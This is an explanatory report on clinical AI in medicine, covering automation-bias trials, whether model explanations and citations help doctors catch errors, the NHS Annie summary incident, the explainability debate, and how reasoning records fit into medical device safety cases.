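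Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In hospitals, any good product will also produce a run of correct outputs before its first serious error, usually far more than ten.

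In a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with recommendations from a systematically biased AI model. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), the clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the model's output did not eliminate the effect.

Clinicians can check more in written reasoning than in a picture, but the reasoning can also persuade them more. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained non-trivial errors.

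### Deliberately wrong advice

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

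Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

The averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the group given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. But the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. A physician who noticed a planted error and ignored it would still have lacked the help that the other group received. The trial therefore measured how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, and automation bias accounts for an unknown part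 of that difference.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an assistant displayed possible diagnoses and brief rationales during the conversation. In the others, it ran unseen in the background, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without its help.

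When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the assistant visible and 38.8% with it hidden. More than two thirds of the apparent copying might therefore have happened anyway, because difficult cases mislead both doctors and models. The remaining 17-percentage-point difference could be due to chance. Doctors also did better with the assistant's help, including the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, though the unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up.

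There is much less evidence from real clinics. In the trial of a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist visits, Tao and colleagues looked for signs that physicians had copied from the chatbot's report. A classifier could not reliably tell their notes from those of physicians who had not received the report. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers did not plant errors, and a doctor can adopt a wrong idea without leaving a recognisable trace in the notes.

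### Seeing the reasoning or only the answer

None of these studies compared doctors who saw the reasoning with doctors who did not, so they cannot isolate its effect. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison by randomly assigning 101 US radiologists to work without help or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. The only errors in the output were GPT-4's own.

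| What the radiologists saw | Cases GPT-4 got right | Gain in accuracy over no help | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 13 of 20 (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points | 30% |

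The reasoning group outperformed the group with little or no explanation by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). The paper attributes the difference to radiologists' improved ability to judge whether GPT-4 was right. This explanation fits the comparison with the list of five, which badly misled radiologists, but not the comparison with the plain answer, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often in both groups.

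Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned in steps. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage after statistically adjusting for this. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the plain answer. That difference was not significant, but having fewer cases also made a difference harder to detect.

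Radiologists seem to have taken little warning from mistakes in GPT-4's reasoning. The reasoning group accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the explanation contained an error, compared with 90.8% when both were right. Accepting the diagnosis was the correct decision for those patients, but it is a problem for an audit because someone who agrees with the answer has little reason to report the faulty step, which could produce a wrong answer for another patient.

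GPT-4 was wrong in only four of the reasoning group's cases and five of the plain-answer group's, so the study is weak evidence on whether reading the reasoning helps clinicians catch errors. A stronger experiment would give every group the same wrong diagnoses and vary only whether they saw the reasoning.

Explanations have helped people more outside medicine. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with an AI model's answers. Participants recovered from 47.5% of the wrong answers when they could read the model's explanation, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. With the explanation, they also agreed with more of the right answers.

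A likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while the doctor in the hip case needs a laboratory result that the model's reasoning leaves out. Explanations should therefore help most when the reader has the relevant facts on the same screen. But even in the LSAT experiment, where checking was about as easy as it can be, participants left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

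Explanations may leave readers without medical training worse off. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which lay people showed more automation bias when they saw explanations, including some from language models. Experienced physicians in these experiments were better at resisting wrong advice.

### Cited sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied whether citations help. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw the answer to each question from CORA, a system that retrieves and cites medical sources. They judged whether each source supported that answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned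 23 right ones.

What they did with CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (76.9%) | 17 of 50 switched (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (34.8%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92.0%) |

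Checking the sources was mostly a good strategy. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source, and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians almost always rejected wrong answers that had no apparent support, but when a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they accepted it in 15 of 23 cases.

The study does not prove that the citations changed the physicians' minds, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive sources. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. The physicians also had to rate every source before moving on, whereas a doctor in a busy clinic may never open one.

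### Changing the way clinicians work

CORA's physicians gave their own answer before they saw the system's, which many people recommend as a defence against automation bias. Because all of them did so, the study cannot show whether it helped. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* has the same limitation. Its 185 medical students ranked their own diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Their accuracy improved, but the paper reports no group that saw the chatbot's suggestions first.

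Clinicians may benefit less from advice if they answer first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. CORA's advice came late and still raised accuracy by 11.8 points, so answering first cannot always reduce the benefit by much.

Answering first also creates a record. If the doctor in the lung clot example had written down a diagnosis before seeing the model's, an investigator could at least rule out copying.

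The best evidence for a change in workflow comes from a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained planted errors for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a coloured traffic light showing the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

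The traffic light showed physicians which cases to doubt, and an explanation rarely does that. The trial tested the light together with the benchmark figure, so either might have produced the gain. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If ChatGPT had made a natural mistake that the other three models shared, the light could have been green, and the physician might have trusted the mistake more than without the light.

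General warnings about AI error are easier to provide. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who had received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. These figures are self-reported, so they don't measure whether participants caught the errors that mattered.

### The Annie incident

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes, though he did not have the disease. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the invitation to a summary in the man's medical record written by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that helps GP practices process incoming documents.

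The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary did not mention the tonsillitis and instead described chest pain and breathlessness from probable heart disease, and type 2 diabetes with a list of drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

A person was supposed to check each summary before filing it. According to an NHS representative, the staff member who checked this one spotted the mistakes and was working on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. The representative called this "a one-off case of human error". Another NHS worker told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

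A better explanation from Annie would not have prevented this, because the reviewer had already noticed the error but failed to correct the record. Nolan does not report how busy the reviewer was, but anyone who works through a queue of documents gets interrupted, and time pressure makes them less likely to reopen the file to check. Software could guard against such mistakes by refusing to file the original once someone has started to edit it, or by comparing the hospital's address with a list of real hospitals.

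The mistake was discovered at a routine blood test the next day, when a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through the record with the patient. As a young man with no symptoms, he was in a good position to notice that the record was wrong, whereas an older patient with several illnesses might have assumed that a doctor had forgotten to mention the diabetes.

Annie was registered as a Class I medical device, the low-risk category in Britain. A clinician must review the output of tools in this class before anyone acts on it or enters it in the record, so Annie's low-risk classification depended on the human check that failed.

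### How far reviewers can be relied on

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a *Lancet* viewpoint, quoted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), that human oversight of medical AI often "collapses into superficial reviews" because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. Trials in this area mostly leave out those conditions. In a trial in Pakistan, physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists long shifts and diminished vigilance among the likely causes of automation bias, but the physicians worked through six cases in one sitting, which cannot reproduce the conditions of a night shift.

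The trials also contain far more errors than a good product would make. In the Pakistan trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed set were wrong. If a reviewer reads 50 summaries a day and one in 500 contains a serious fabrication, the reviewer will see one every two weeks. By then they will have read hundreds of summaries that needed no correction, and will probably be reading less carefully.

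A system can become safer even as its reviewers become less attentive, if the model's error rate falls enough. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, 3.5% of its outputs are wrong and get through. If a better model is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers have become so trusting that they catch only 20% of its errors, 1.6% are wrong and get through. The second system is safer on average, but its human check contributes very little, and a safety argument that relied on that check would be misleading.

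Reviewers can also make things worse by rejecting good advice. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, and BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. At Penda, officers often disregarded red alerts that experts considered mostly sound. Training clinicians to be more sceptical could therefore help them catch more bad advice but also lead them to reject more good advice. Reviewers add most when they have information the model lacks, as the nurse did with the patient in the room.

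Clinicians could lose some of the skill they need to catch a model's errors over time. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use models as answer engines may become worse at forming their own list of possible diagnoses and recognising when a patient is deteriorating. Much of the evidence comes from opinion pieces and surveys, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is large, asking clinicians for their own judgement first will protect patients less each year as that judgement gets worse. Hospitals also cannot assume that doctors will learn from a model's mistakes by themselves, because *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

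The reply is that hospitals can design human review and measure whether it works. A commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, proposes that reviewers need to know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. Annie's reviewer apparently knew enough to see that the summary was wrong and had the authority to change it, but the intervention failed because the wrong version was saved.

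A hospital that meets those conditions would still have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It could add invented patients to a training copy of the system, put wrong doses and missing allergies in some of the model's outputs, and count how many of these errors reach the final record. The Annie case would have counted as a success if the only measure had been the errors that reviewers flagged. The hospital should also include correct outputs, to see how often reviewers reject good advice, and run some of the tests at the end of a shift.

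A hospital could use the same method to decide whether to display the model's reasoning. It would show the reasoning to half of the reviewers and give both groups the same errors to find. If the reviewers who saw the reasoning were faster and more confident but caught no more errors, the hospital would do better to keep the reasoning in the log for investigators and show clinicians the dated laboratory results instead.

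## Is an explanation needed if the outcomes are good?

If a trial showed that patients did better with a decision-support system, a hospital might reasonably ask whether it needs to know how the system reaches its advice. Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists were debating this before language models reached clinics, mostly about programs that read scans or predict risks. They call such a program a black box if people cannot follow how it works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

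### The case for judging by results

The philosopher Alex London made the best-known case for putting results before explanations in 2019. As Blackman and Veerapen recount, London argued that doctors often do not know why their treatments work. They prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, for example, without knowing how it works. When causal knowledge is this patchy, he thinks careful testing is a better guide than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

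London also warns that a preference for less accurate systems can harm patients, since a test that misses more disease leaves more people untreated. Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical argument. Let A be all the algorithms that could do a task, and E the explainable ones among them. Because E is part of A:

best performance in E ≤ best performance in A

Requiring explainability cannot make the best possible algorithm any better. But hospitals can only buy algorithms that developers have managed to build, and the requirement could still improve those if developers find more mistakes in a model they can read.

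*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends black boxes with a theory called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor has good reason to believe a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that the process is reliable can come from checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, the system's record in use, and expert judgement. None of these requires anyone to see inside the algorithm. But a language model's record covers a particular version, which its maker may soon replace.

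Durán and Jongsma also think that a reliable result does not determine what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One cautious doctor might give antibiotics immediately, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The prediction is compatible with both decisions, and knowing how the algorithm detected the risk would not help the doctors choose.

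### Explanations after the fact

Other critics doubt that the available explanations explain much. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to deliver the promised trust and transparency in decisions about individual patients.

According to Babic, Gerke and colleagues in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), developers usually explain a black-box model by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. The paper says this gives users "ersatz understanding", because the second model's reasons may not be the black box's. Changing a few pixels in an image can also produce a very different explanation. After a mistake, an investigator may have to combine several such approximations, which could obscure the cause. Babic and colleagues want regulators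 to put more weight on clinical trials instead, at least for some higher-risk devices. The experiments in which explanations misled clinicians support their caution about relying on explanations.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares their distrust of these explanations but wants developers to replace the black box. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, so a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that predicts the outputs well may give the wrong reasons. Suppose a program predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race, a rule that uses race could imitate the program fairly well. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would read, wrongly, that race was the reason.

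Rudin recommends models that people can follow directly, and says they often perform as well as complex ones on structured data, such as tables of meaningful measurements. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. More inputs also mean more typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is about 73% (1 − 0.99^130).

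Rudin's work on electrical grid failures in New York is the best reply to the argument about the ceiling. The algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results let the team correct the data and significantly improve the predictions.

This approach is harder to apply to free text, because no existing three-rule model can read a referral letter. But developers can use a language model to extract facts from the text and an explainable system to act on them. *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering* describes using a language model to help prepare the inputs for an explainable predictor. UpDoc similarly pairs a conversational agent with fixed dosing rules. The language model remains opaque, but a clinician can compare each fact it extracts with the patient's notes.

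### The asthma example

Both sides of this debate cite a model that treated asthma as protective in patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma did better because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care. Supporters of explanation see the model's treatment of asthma as a dangerous error that people can catch if they can read the model. London replies, in a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, that calling this bias assumes the model was meant to estimate risk independently of the care patients currently receive.

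London is right that the prediction could be accurate for patients who receive the usual care. The model would therefore score well on past records of patients with asthma, but that accuracy alone is not enough. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed intensive care, a trial might reveal the problem only after some of those patients had gone without that care. Someone who could read the model might have spotted the danger on the first day. An explanation can therefore be useful even to people who care only about outcomes, because it can help them decide what to test before patients are harmed.

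### Consent, appeals and the duty to give reasons

Some arguments for explanation would apply even if the outcomes were excellent. One is that patients cannot give informed consent to advice that nobody can explain. Opponents answer that consent has only ever required an understanding of risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen add that up to two thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, yet doctors still treat them with their consent.

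The philosopher Berman Chan, quoted by Blackman and Veerapen, thinks that a doctor who can explain an upsetting diagnosis may keep the patient from denying it and so make treatment more likely to work. This seems right, but the patient mostly needs a medical explanation, such as what the scan shows, and an account of the program's calculations would rarely help. Patients also need options. A system that ranks treatments only by how long patients survive may fail someone who would rather avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma attribute this problem to the lack of choice rather than to opacity, since a perfectly transparent system could rank treatments the same way.

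The right to contest a decision is a stronger argument for explanations. People cannot easily dispute a refusal of treatment without knowing the reasons for it. Babic and colleagues accept this despite their criticism of explanations. If a system used predicted kidney damage to allocate scarce dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model, even if it were less accurate.

Blackman and Veerapen think this argument rules out black boxes that act alone, but not those that advise a person, because a patient can challenge that person's decision. This reasoning holds only if the person actually makes the decision. A reviewer who accepts almost every recommendation may not know the reasons for the decision either.

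Clinicians have a duty to give reasons too. Performance figures can help a doctor who disagrees with a black box, although some authors argue that she has no rational way to resolve the conflict. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, a doctor does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.2), and only the doctor is right in 8% (0.1 × 0.8). When they disagree, the model is therefore right about 69% of the time. A doctor who always deferred would still be wrong in almost a third of disagreements, and good reasons might help the doctor identify which ones.

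### Does the drug analogy hold?

Ratti and Zuchowski point out in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* that testing a drug establishes the dose and timing, which patients should take it, and what outcome to expect, as well as whether the molecule works. The further a patient is from those conditions, the less reliable the drug becomes. They conclude that drug trials can inspire tests of AI but would need to be adapted. Developers would have to specify the intended users, the input data, the measures of performance and the system's purpose, since a system that has proved reliable for informing a decision may not be reliable enough to make it.

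Some AI systems suit this kind of testing well. Ratti and Zuchowski describe a trial in which 80,033 women had their mammograms checked by either two human readers or one reader with AI. Early results showed similar rates of cancer detection and much less work for staff with AI. But that AI had one kind of input and a narrow task. A general language model has neither limit, and an update can change the product after the trial ends.

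Even narrow systems can fail in a new place. The philosopher Thomas Grote, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, gives the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the images unusable.

A slightly higher dose of a drug usually has a similar effect, which helps doctors generalise from trial participants to similar patients. Language models respond less predictably to small differences. In the Oxford trial, descriptions of a "terrible" headache and the "worst headache ever" got opposite advice.

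The analogy also leaves out how useful a known mechanism can be. Because doctors know how the body handles morphine, they can foresee the danger to the woman with the broken hip without waiting for a trial in patients like her. Doctors can use a drug without understanding how it works, but understanding helps them treat patients whom nobody has studied. If researchers understood a language model well enough, that knowledge would likewise help with patients unlike those in its tests.

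The drug analogy holds fairly well if a hospital freezes the model, its instructions and its document collection, and uses the system only to check whether discharge summaries omit a recorded allergy. Staff can then describe the inputs, count the missed allergies and repeat the test after any change. Good results would justify using the system without an explanation for each output, and a clinician could check any flagged allergy against the record.

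Freezing the model has drawbacks, though. The model would lack information about new drugs, the hospital might change its summary template, and the vendor might withdraw that version. Freezing would also do little for a general chatbot, because users could still ask it anything.

### Do doctors do any better?

Doctors cannot fully explain their own judgements, and the reasons they give may be reconstructed afterwards. Durán and Jongsma argue that, since people accept such explanations from humans, demanding full technical transparency from AI may be asking too much. They add that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them. Blackman and Veerapen support the general argument but reject this example, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics.

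A doctor's reasons can be useful even if they are partly reconstructed afterwards, because they commit the doctor to reasoning the same way in similar cases. If a doctor says she chose fentanyl because of a patient's kidney failure, colleagues can expect her to consider the next patient's kidneys too, and can challenge her if she does not. A language model's explanation in one conversation usually has no effect on the next. Colleagues can question the model too, but its reply may not describe how it reached its answer.

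A developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model at once, though retraining may change other behaviour. Until the developer does so, the fault can affect every hospital that uses the model, whereas one doctor's bad habit mostly affects that doctor's patients. Punishing software achieves nothing, so the maker, the hospital or the clinician has to answer for the harm, and they need enough information to find out what went wrong.

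Models are much easier to test than doctors. Researchers can show a model the same patient 50 times in minutes, changing one fact each time, whereas a doctor would remember the earlier versions. It therefore makes sense to accept weaker explanations from a model than from a doctor only if someone has run those tests.

### Explanations in ordinary language

Babic and colleagues criticised explanations produced by a second model. A language model writes its own explanation, and a chain of thought can influence the answer that follows, so the objection that explanations are produced after the fact does not fully apply. But the risk of false understanding may be greater, because the text reads like a colleague's reasoning even when it omits what changed the answer, as it did in the hint experiments.

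*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) says that explanations in medicine must reflect the real reasons for a decision, and links this faithfulness to explicit control over how the model decides. UpDoc's dosing rules meet that standard because they determine the dose, whereas a chain of thought meets it only to the extent that it influences the answer.

*Data over dialogue* (2025) argues that the focus on explanation has led people to neglect justification. An explanation in this sense gives the causes of the model's answer, while a justification gives reasons to think the answer is right. Language models can offer justifications that a heat map on a scan cannot. In the lung clot example, the swollen calf and the long flight could justify the scan even if the model had relied on the referral letter instead.

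*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) recommends that medical AI explanations prioritise causal reasoning and the needs of different readers. A language model can easily explain why morphine is dangerous in kidney failure, and a doctor may find this causal account of what happens in the body more useful than a description of the model. But a model can also write a fluent justification for a wrong answer, so a justification is weak evidence until someone checks it. If the model has found a pattern that medicine cannot yet explain, nobody can check its reasons against medical knowledge, and the doctor has to rely on the model's measured performance.

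### Which purposes need an explanation?

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* contrasts a "Validation View" with an "Explanation View" and suggests that explanations matter more in some settings, such as when a system is new. How people intend to use an explanation matters at least as much as the setting.

| Purpose | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a system helps patients | Measured performance | Even a faithful explanation cannot show whether patients recover |
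| Using a frozen system for one narrow task | Measured performance, with new tests after any change | The tests can cover the inputs the system will receive |
| Getting consent to treatment | Risks, benefits and alternatives, which a clinician can explain | The model's calculations rarely help a patient choose |
| Advising on an unusual patient | A justification that the clinician can check | Average accuracy may not apply to this patient |
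| Rationing treatment | Rules that people can read in advance | Patients need to know the grounds to dispute a refusal |
| Investigating an error | A faithful explanation, or experiments that reveal the cause | A convincing but false explanation may lead to the wrong repair |

The same product can serve several of these purposes. A hospital might adopt a sepsis tool because of a good trial and need no explanation for most of its alerts, but still need to find out why it missed sepsis in a particular child.

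## How can reasoning records be used in a safety case?

Before a hospital uses a clinical AI system, such as a sepsis tool, someone has to judge from the trial results, the human checks and any reasoning records whether it is safe enough. A safety case does this by splitting the claim that the system is safe enough into smaller claims and giving evidence for each. A chain of thought can be good evidence for some of these claims and nearly worthless for others.

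### How the argument fits together

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, using a set of symbols called Goal Structuring Notation. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on using language models to review these trees, describes their parts. Goals are the claims, strategies summarise how the writers will argue for a claim, and solutions are the evidence. Context sets the scope, and assumptions are statements the writers accept as true without support. A hollow diamond marks an unfinished line of argument.

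A sceptical reader should start with the assumptions and the diamonds. For clinical AI, a common assumption is that a clinician will notice a wrong answer, although hospitals could measure how often clinicians do.

Developers can also start from an argument pattern, a reusable template of the claims and evidence that a convincing case needs. For healthcare decision support, *Ethical Assurance* (2021) suggests that developers would probably have to show that users can interpret the system's confidence estimates. It also warns that most patterns generalise only to a limited extent. Another risk is that a team can put screenshots of a chain of thought under "explainability" in the template and mistake them for proof that the system is explainable.

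### ISO 14971 and the NHS standards

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, adds controls, judges the risk that remains and keeps checking after sale. The current edition replaced the 2007 edition in 2019 and added a definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" (Brennan, 2019, *Newly Revised ISO Standard Will Help Device Manufacturers Address Risk Management*).

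Under the standard, manufacturers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures to the device, and only then rely on warnings, instructions and training. A chain of thought on a clinician's screen is closest to the last of these, because it prevents harm only if the clinician reads it and acts on it.

In June 2026, ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2:2026, which gives guidance on applying its risk management standard, ISO 14971, to machine learning. The guidance does not change the standard's requirements, as Qualio's *ISO 14971 in the age of AI* points out, and it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models fit the guidance's own definition of machine learning. Makers of clinical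 language models therefore have the general standard but no ISO guidance on applying it to language models.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. The current versions are 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents throughout development. In *Clinical Safety*, NHS England asks suppliers for a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log. The log must track each hazard from discovery through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with dates or version numbers.

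The legal position is not entirely clear. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that this work is legally required, but the review says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current standards. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, which can cover IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers.

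Compliance appears to be poor. Tandem Health (2026), which sells an AI tool for writing clinical notes, cites a study of almost 15,000 digital deployments in the NHS, of which only 25% were fully assured against the two standards. Every focus group in NHS England's review named AI governance as one of the gaps. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

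### Published material for language models

Complete public safety cases for clinical language models are hard to find. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organisations that adopt AI note-taking to develop a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring framework, but says example templates are still in development. Londonwide LMCs, which represents London's GPs, tells practices in *Use and adoption of AI ambient scribes in general practice* to update the safety case where necessary after incidents and changes.

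Parts of such an argument are public. In *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues set out a way to measure errors in medical summaries. Several of them worked for TORTUS, a company that makes note-taking software. TORTUS says that the assessment of harm follows DCB0129's principles. The assessment also assumes the worst case, in which no clinician reviews or corrects the note. Other developers should make the same assumption, because it shows how dangerous the product would be if the human check failed.

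*SafeMed-R1* (2026) presents what it calls an evidence package for a Chinese clinical reasoning model. The package links each item of reasoning used to supervise the model to clinicians' scores, their edits and the decisions that settled disagreements. An auditor could therefore see who approved the training material, but would learn little about whether the trained model reasons the same way with a patient.

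The MHRA has also published developers' reports from its AI Airlock programme in *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. The regulator helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but the developers ran the tests and analysed the results.

### An illustrative case: chest pain

Suppose a hospital wants to offer an app in which adults with new chest pain describe their symptoms to a language model. The app recommends calling an ambulance, being seen the same day or booking a routine appointment. A nurse reviews any recommendation less urgent than calling an ambulance before the patient sees it. The hospital, the app and all the figures are invented.

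The main hazard is under-triage. Someone who is having a heart attack might receive advice to wait, and die. The hospital's central claim could be:

> Before any nurse's check, this version of the app recommends too little urgency in fewer than 1 in 1,000 adult chest-pain emergencies.

The hospital would have to justify the figure, perhaps by comparing it with the performance of the nurses who now answer the telephone. It would also need a claim about unnecessary referrals, because an app could avoid missing any emergencies by sending everybody to hospital.

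Under-triage has several causes, and each needs its own control:

| Cause | Control | Evidence for the control | Use of reasoning records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient does not mention an important symptom | Fixed questions that every patient must answer | Tests with untrained users | Show which symptoms the model took into account, if the text is faithful |
| The model underrates the symptoms | Software sends certain combinations of symptoms straight to "ambulance", whatever the model recommends | Results on past emergencies, with and without the rule | May reveal a bad habit, such as treating youth as reassuring |
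| The nurse approves a wrong recommendation | The nurse records a judgement before seeing the app's | Planted errors, counted in the advice finally sent | May help or mislead the nurse |
| The patient misunderstands the advice | One clear instruction at the top of the reply | What test users decide to do | None |
| An update changes the advice | No release without a new test | The new results | May give early warning of a change |

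The evidence column is important because controls can fail in unexpected ways. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* quotes the study's senior researcher as saying that ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves. A hazard log that listed only "crisis alert" as a control would not have shown this failure.

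### What a clean test can show

Now suppose the hospital tests the app on 3,000 representative emergencies and it misses none. The true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^3000, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001

With no misses in 3,000 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000. When there are no misses, this upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 cases without a miss, while a single miss among the 3,000 would raise it to about 1 in 630.

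The hospital's bound depends heavily on the test cases being representative. Suppose 10% of real emergencies involve people who describe a heart attack as indigestion, but only 30 of the 3,000 test cases do. Finding no misses in those 30 cases is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 10% in that group. The overall miss rate could then be about 1 in 100, ten times the bound the hospital calculated.

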